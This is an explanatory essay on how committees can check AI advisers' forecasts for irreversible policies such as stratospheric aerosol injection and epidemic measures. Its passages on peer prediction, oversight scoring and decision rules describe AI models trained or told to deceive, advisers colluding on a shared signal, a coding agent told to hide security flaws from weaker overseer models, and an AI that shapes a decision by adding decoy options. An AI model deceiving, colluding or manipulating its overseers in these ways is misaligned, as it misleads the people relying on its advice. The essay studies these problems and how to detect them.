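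The best-known evidence for the method comes from 45 expert studies, in which it beat equal weighting 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison scored the experts on the same seed questions that had set their weights. A later analysis of 62 studies was fairer because it used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, although the test questions were still seed questions from the same study. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, part of a dispute about sea-level rise, cites this analysis in the method's defence.

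The number of seed questions can also overstate how much evidence they provide. If several ask about rainfall in neighbouring countries during one unusual year, an expert whose ranges were reasonable could miss them all for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Telling similar experts apart takes many more questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

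Zheng and Zhang adapted the idea to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026). They used a fifth of the questions in each exam subject as seeds and gave more weight to models that had put high probability on the right answers. On a difficult exam, a mixed panel of seven models scored 87.8% with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights, while the best model alone scored 88.0%. Weighting therefore reduced the effect of weaker models on the panel's score, but it didn't make the panel better than its best model.

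The seed and test questions in that experiment came from the same subjects, so it provides little evidence about whether skill carries over to a different kind of question. Policy questions often require skill to carry over in this way. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past changes in food prices as seeds and asked experts about future prices under different forms of Brexit. Past prices are a sensible choice, but someone who understands ordinary price swings may not be the best judge of how a new trade border would affect prices.

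Skill seems most likely to carry over when the seed questions and the real one depend on the same evidence and causes. For SAI, questions about how particles spread after an eruption meet this condition for predictions about the particles, but not for predictions of rainfall decades later. The committee could test the transfer by using particle questions to set the weights, then checking whether those weights improve predictions of rainfall in new, unpublished climate simulations. If they don't, there is little reason to use them to predict real rainfall.

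Language models may also have read the answers to the seed questions. One precaution is to ask about measurements that nobody has made yet. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* used seed questions whose answers the organisers could learn during the study, after the experts had replied.

### What do the answers reveal about other advisers' answers?

A circle of radius 1 that rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times before it gets back to where it started. Most people say 3, because the larger circumference is three times the smaller, but travelling around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. A person who can't solve the puzzle could therefore find the better solver by asking everybody what the others will say.

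This is the intuition behind peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models, and Qiu and colleagues use the circle puzzle in their slides. In their version, the advisers only answer the question. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely a second adviser's answer is, first without seeing the first adviser's answer and then after seeing it. The first adviser's score is

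ln P(second answer | first answer) − ln P(second answer).

An answer scores well if it helps to predict what other advisers say.

An invented case shows why honesty can pay. Two advisers say whether a region will get drier, and both possibilities are equally likely. Each adviser has separate evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Before seeing any answer, the predictor expects each reply half of the time. Agreement therefore scores ln(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.31 and disagreement scores ln(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.45. If the second adviser and the predictor are honest, the first can expect these scores:

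| What the first adviser does | How often the two agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what its evidence suggests | 68% | 0.07 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite | 32% | −0.21 |

Suppose that both advisers copy their answers from the same paper, which is right only half of the time. They always agree, so with a predictor that accounts for this, each scores ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69, ten times the honest score. The advisers may sincerely believe the paper, and peer prediction rewards them for reporting that belief. This is a serious weakness because language models often make the same mistakes. Advisers could also collude deliberately, by agreeing to base their answers on any signal they can all see. Two advisers who always reported the opposite of their evidence would also agree as often as honest ones do.

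Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models that had been trained or told to deceive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor was about 60 times smaller than the model. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. A weak predictor can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what the advisers say, which increases the difference in score between helpful and misleading answers.

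The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.66 across topics in science, technology and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method was also better at comparing models over many questions than at identifying individual correct answers. For individual answers, the correlation was at most 0.19 and fell below zero with the largest predictor, though correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low for any such score. A committee with one large decision to make needs to identify an individual correct answer, which is the task the method did worse at.

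Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four advisers were deceptive. With one predictor, the scores favoured the honest advisers when only one of the four was lying, but favoured the liars when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, the scores still favoured the honest advisers when two were lying, and the results were mixed when three were. They prove that honesty is a stable strategy when everyone starts from the same assumptions, and approximately stable in a large, varied group whose members start from different ones. They leave collusion as an open problem. Adding people to the group might help, as their slides suggest, if those people rely on different evidence.

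### What can specialists rule out?

Yin and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy from rejected options, described at the start, uses knowledge that people still have when a whole problem is beyond them. The formula is easy to derive. Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of them is right, and the AI system picks the right one with probability A. A specialist rules out one wrong option, and each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out. When the system is wrong, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it has picked that option. The share of questions on which it does so is therefore

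h = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

This is the general form of the earlier four-option rule, in which h = 0.1 gave an accuracy of 70%. Yin and colleagues write it as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q = 1 − h.

A rejection contains less information than a correct answer. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, it takes almost four rejections to match the precision of one known answer. This difference grows with the number of options. On a small set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries, the rejections produced an accuracy estimate of 11%, with a typical error of 16 points, while the known answers gave 19%. The researchers created all the rejections from answers they already had, so the tests confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably real specialists would reject options.

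The formula also fails if specialists choose which option to reject. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, picks each of two tempting wrong options 15% of the time, and never picks a third, absurd one. If specialists always reject the absurd option, h is 0 and the estimated accuracy is 100%. If they always reject the same tempting option, h is 0.15 and the estimate is 55%. Yin and colleagues avoid this by choosing a specialist at random and asking only about that specialist's option.

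Nobody can arrange this for an open policy choice such as how to cool the planet. A plan can combine any latitudes and amounts, so there is no complete list of wrong options to draw from. Several plans might also be acceptable, or none. An ozone specialist can say that a plan would damage the ozone layer, but can't confirm that a plan that spares it is the best one. Accuracy is also the share of many questions answered correctly, and the governments have only one decision to make. Yin and colleagues accept that their labels may have no clear meaning for open-ended problems that are hard to turn into multiple choice.

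Specialists can still veto a plan that fails in their own field. If an ozone specialist, a monsoon specialist and an aircraft engineer each have a veto, the committee will avoid some bad plans without calculating anyone's accuracy. A plan that survives may still be poor, especially if it causes harm in a field that nobody on the committee covers.

### Can early results stand in for late ones?

When the truth will come out too late, an overseer can score the adviser on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. A central bank might look at the public's inflation expectations instead of waiting two years for inflation itself.

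In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the patients who took them died more than twice as often.

A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

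late effect = b × (early effect) + d.

Here *b* is how much the late result changes for each unit of change in the early one, and *d* is the policy's effect on the late result by all other routes. Someone who relies on the early result assumes that *b* is known and *d* is zero. In a hypothetical epidemic, past experience suggests that each 10% cut in infections during the first month means 8% fewer deaths over the year. A new measure cuts infections by 30%, so the overseer expects 24% fewer deaths. But the measure also delays many infections until winter, when hospitals are full, and this adds deaths equal to 30% of the number there would have been without the measure. Total deaths therefore rise by 6% instead of falling by 24%.

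Early results can mislead even if the policy has no such side effects:

- The two results may have moved together in the past only because something else caused both. Changing the first then does nothing to the second.
- The policy may change the relationship, as the Lucas critique warns.
- An adviser that developers have trained on the early result may find ways to improve it that don't help later. For example, an adviser scored on next month's infections has no reason to count lost schooling.

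To check a surrogate, researchers need past cases in which they observed both the early and late results of similar policies. Central banks have many such cases for ordinary rate changes, while governments have only a few for long school closures. There are none for SAI, because volcanic eruptions fade before their slow effects can appear.

Without such cases, the safest use of an early measurement is to test a step the plan requires, such as particle growth in SAI. A bad result counts against the adviser, but a good one provides little evidence about rainfall in 2060.

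The table lists what each method can detect. The first four methods could miss a mistake that the advisers and the specialists all share, and early measurements would reveal it only if it had early effects.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Answers that can't all be right | Wrong answers that fit together |
| Seed questions | Overconfidence and ignorance on similar questions | Errors that appear only under new conditions |
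| Peer prediction | Random or deceptive answers from a minority of advisers | Collusion, and mistakes that most advisers share |
| Rejections by specialists | The error rate on multiple-choice questions; serious faults in a plan | Which of the remaining plans is best; harm outside the specialists' fields |
| Early indicators | Failure of a step that the plan depends on | Late effects that arise in other ways |

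## How should one decide when a mistake cannot be undone?

After all these checks, a committee may still be unable to confirm a plan in which nobody has found a fault. If the plan is permanent, the committee can also wait instead of accepting or rejecting it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, developed a way to calculate the value of keeping an option open.

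### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a permanent act has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 30. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A committee that had to decide today, and cared only about the average result, would go ahead. If it can wait at a cost of 1, the best choice depends on what it would learn in the meantime:

| What the committee learns | What it does next | Expected value |
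|---|---|---|
| The truth | Acts only if the act is good | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
| The result of a test that is right 80% of the time | Acts only if the result is favourable | 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 − 1 = 4.2 |
| The truth half of the time, otherwise nothing | Acts unless it has learned that the act is bad | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 4 |
| Nothing | Acts anyway | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for how much waiting improves on the best immediate choice, which is 7 − 2 = 5 in the first row. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a landowner who can preserve a forest this year and still clear it next year, but can't undo clearing it. This asymmetry makes waiting valuable even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

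In the last row, waiting is worse than acting at once. The OECD chapter makes the same point, that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Under the corresponding rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), businesses should invest only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information gained.

The chance to learn also makes disagreements about probability less important. If the committee must choose between acting now and never acting, it should act when the chance of success is above 75%. It would therefore act on an adviser's estimate of 80% but not on one of 74%, although nobody can check either figure. But if waiting would reveal whether the action would succeed, waiting is best for any chance of success between 10% and about 97%, so members who disagree strongly about the odds could still agree to wait.

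Option value doesn't always justify caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly prefer to keep their standard of living steady over time. Option value can also be small. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit other countries.

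The case for delaying SAI differs from one uncertainty to another. It may be worth waiting for experiments on how the particles grow and spread. But governments can't get direct evidence of SAI's effect on regional rainfall by waiting, although better climate models might narrow that uncertainty.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

The calculation above needs a probability, but an AI adviser's figure for an untried policy may rest on assumptions that few people would accept. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls such exact predictions "incredible certitude". Manski recommends starting with the range of answers that the data allow without any assumption about the missing outcomes, then showing how each added assumption narrows that range.

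Suppose that in an epidemic, 60% of regions close their schools, and hospitals cope in 70% of those regions. The other 40% keep schools open, and hospitals cope in half of them. An official wants to know how often hospitals would cope if every region closed its schools. The regions that did close them contribute 0.6 × 70 = 42 percentage points. Nobody knows what would have happened in the rest if they had closed theirs, so they could add anything from 0 to 40 points. The answer is therefore between 42% and 82%. The same reasoning gives 20% to 80% for keeping every school open.

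The two ranges overlap, so the data alone can't show which policy is better. Comparing 70% with 50% would settle the question only if the regions that closed were otherwise like those that didn't. Even the ranges are valid only if one region's policy doesn't affect another's hospitals, which is doubtful when infections cross borders.

The width of each range equals the share of regions that did something else. For a policy that nobody has tried, that share is 100%, and the range covers every possible result. Only assumptions can narrow it, such as the laws of physics or a belief that the truth lies somewhere among the existing climate models. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

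Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply this argument to AI. They report that machine-learning researchers usually fill gaps in data with artificial values, assuming the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions and reported a range. They also see no sign that the current kind of AI will do better than people at finding credible assumptions.

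Their logical point applies to any adviser, however capable, because more data of the same kind never shows the outcome of the option not taken. Their prediction about AI is less certain, because credible assumptions often come from knowledge of the subject, and an AI system may draw on more knowledge of the stratosphere than the committee has. The committee could therefore ask it for a range under each set of assumptions and have specialists judge which assumptions are credible.

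Even when such a range is wide, the committee can learn from it that its choice will depend on assumptions and values, and there are rules for choosing in that situation. Some people still find these ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran came to that view after helping to propose a similar analysis of surveys in 1954.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The first step is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible future and better in at least one. Rules differ on how to choose among the rest. Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, the committee picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought this too pessimistic and suggested what is now called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result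 any option would have achieved then. The committee picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a way to improve decisions without first improving predictions. Analysts simulate each plan in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan or compare its weaknesses with those of other plans. In RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, they repeat these steps until the decision-makers settle on a plan. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* recounts how seven US states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable.

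Analysts often measure robustness by counting the futures in which a plan does acceptably well. The table compares that count with minimax regret. The payoffs are invented and measure how much better or worse each plan is than having no SAI programme. Here, a payoff of −2 or higher counts as acceptable.

| Plan | Mild side effects | Moderate side effects | Severe side effects | Largest regret | Acceptable futures |
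|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 10 | 2 | −30 | 30 | 2 of 3 |
| Small programme | 6 | 1 | −5 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 of 3 |

Governments that used minimax regret would choose the small programme. Those that used maximin, or wanted an acceptable result in as many futures as possible, would choose no programme. The rules disagree because regret includes missed gains, and governments with no programme would miss a gain of 10 if the side effects were mild. If they could accept a loss of 5, the small programme would also be acceptable in all three futures, and they might prefer it for its gains. How much loss to accept is a value judgement for the governments.

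A weakness of minimax regret is that an AI system that draws up the list of options could change the decision by adding an option that everybody rejects. Suppose it adds a different cooling method with payoffs of −12, −12 and 6. The new method's largest regret is 22, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the third future from 0 to 6. The small programme's largest regret rises to 11, while that of having no programme stays at 10, so the governments would now choose no programme. Reviewers can check for this by removing each rejected option in turn and seeing whether the choice changes.

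When a government can choose different options for different places, minimax regret usually favours doing so. In the school example, closing schools everywhere could do at most 80 − 42 = 38 percentage points worse than opening them everywhere, while opening them everywhere could do at most 82 − 20 = 62 points worse than closing them. By Manski's formula, the government should close schools in 62 / (62 + 38) = 62% of regions, which cuts the largest possible regret to about 24 points. Using both options would also produce evidence about each. But some policies cannot be divided this way, such as SAI or the main interest rate in a country with one currency.

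Robust decision making also suits an overseer because it lists the conditions under which the plan would fail, so somebody can watch for them. The economists who tested interest-rate rules in rival models did something similar. Both approaches can miss a failure that none of the models can represent.

Manski accepts that these rules can show that a choice is reasonable, but not that it is the best. A committee that presents its choice as optimal is probably relying on an assumption it has not stated.

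### Acting in stages

A small first step can be better than waiting if it provides the same information. Suppose the committee in the first example can carry out a tenth of the act, learn whether the act is good, and then either finish or stop. The committee gains the full 10 if the act is good and loses only 3 if it is bad. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, compared with 7 for waiting. But if the harm appears only at full scale, the committee learns nothing from the first step, and the expected value falls back to 2.

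The harm also has to show up before the next step. Suppose governments expand an SAI programme evenly over 20 years, and a harmful change in rainfall takes 10 years to detect. The programme will have reached half its full size before anyone sees the problem. Expanding more slowly helps less than one might expect, because a smaller programme's effects take longer to detect.

Triggers are results, agreed in advance and written into the decision record, that would make the governments pause, reverse or speed up the plan. Each trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a response and somebody with the authority to carry it out.

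More triggers are not always safer. Suppose the governments watch five independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If any alarm ended the programme at once, a false alarm would probably end it within the decade, and the warming it had masked would return quickly. It would be sensible to pause the expansion and investigate first, then phase out the programme gradually if a second kind of measurement confirms the problem.

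### Can an AI system's caution be adjusted automatically?

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method for overriding an AI system's choice as its overseers' concern accumulates. The AI system gives each possible action a score for usefulness. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score each action, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between the score they give it and the score they give the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

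usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action, the system observes how much harm resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts its caution:

new λ = λ + η × (harm − α).

Here α is the average rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. Harm above the target makes the system more cautious, and harm below it makes the system less so. Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* decisions, the average harm is at most

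α + [(L − λ₀) / η + 1] / n,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and L is a level at which the system always takes the default. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that the default never does any harm.

In one test, an AI coding agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 software problems. In about half of the problems, the researchers had told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten weaker models oversaw the agent. With a target of 5%, the method let through a flawed solution 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% when the agent always used the most thorough solution.

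The system could meet the target just by taking the default often enough, so meeting it does not show that the overseers could recognise the flaws. A better measure of how much useful work survived is the share of problems solved, which was 14.3% for the method, 12.0% for always taking the default and 29.0% for the unrestrained agent. Picking the thorough solution at random for 9% of the problems, and the default for the rest, would have let through about as many flaws and solved about 13.5%. The overseers' judgement therefore added only about two solved problems out of 300. They seem to have helped more in a text-based game, where setting a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's score.

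The guarantee is of little use for a single permanent act. With a target of 5%, a starting caution of 0, an L of 2 and an η of 0.1, it limits average harm to 7.1% after 1,000 decisions and 26% after 100. After one decision the limit is 2,105%, which rules nothing out because harm can't exceed 100%. Starting with more caution doesn't fix this, unless the system is so cautious that it takes the default anyway.

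The feedback that the method needs is also missing. The method can handle harm that appears late if there are many later decisions to adjust, but governments might choose an SAI strategy only once, and they would learn about any harm only after making that choice. Overman and Bayati say that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

A low average risk per decision can also leave a high risk of catastrophe overall. A system with a 0.1% chance of disaster at each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore study the chance of avoiding disaster across all decisions. They point out that most guarantees for learning systems assume that the system can recover from every mistake. In their model, the system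 can ask a mentor what to do.

They prove that, in general, a system must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The system can gradually stop asking if its mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with a rule for acting alone in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones. The first use of SAI would be unfamiliar, so the system should ask, but no mentor has done it before. The system is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, who may be wrong.

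A committee could still use the overseers' scores as a warning. If several overseers rate a plan very differently from the default, the committee has a reason to examine the plan more closely. People would have to decide how much weight to give the warning, with no guarantee about the result.

### When waiting is the mistake

In the first example, even waiting for the whole truth isn't worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds 6. In a fast epidemic, the loss can pass such a limit within days. If infections double every four days, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence will face about 11 times as many infections. It can lift restrictions later, but it can't bring back people who died while it waited. Closing schools also does lasting harm to children's education, so neither choice is fully reversible. The decision depends on how the lasting harm from acting too early compares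 with the lasting harm from acting too late.

The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable if warming turns out to be mild, but warming that builds up during a delay may be irreversible. For SAI, waiting could let ice sheets lose ice that won't return for centuries, while starting could commit later governments to a programme that is dangerous to stop suddenly.

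Cautious rules can also favour whoever defines the default. In the payoff table, having no programme could never count as a loss, because the table measured every plan against it. Suppose warming without SAI makes the world worse by 8 compared with today's climate. If the table used today's climate as the baseline, every number would fall by 8, even though the plans' effects would be the same. Having no programme would then be unacceptable in all three futures, while the full and small programmes would each be acceptable in one. Minimax regret would still favour the small programme, because it depends only on the differences between plans.

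Overman and Bayati's method has this problem in a stronger form. It assumes that the default is harmless and penalises any difference from it, including an improvement. Suppose the default in an epidemic is to do nothing, and ten overseers each rate its safety at 2 out of 10 and the safety of early restrictions at 8. The penalty for the restrictions would be 60, and it would be larger if the overseers thought them even safer. An official could therefore block action by naming inaction as the default, or prolong existing restrictions by naming those as the default.

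A committee can limit this by treating inaction as a plan with its own projected harms, assumptions and critics. A committee that decides to wait should state what evidence it is waiting for, when it expects that evidence, and what it will do if the evidence doesn't arrive. In an epidemic, officials could impose restrictions for three weeks while they measure how many infected people need hospital care, and require a new vote to extend them. If they chose to wait, they could set a number of hospital admissions at which restrictions would begin without another meeting.
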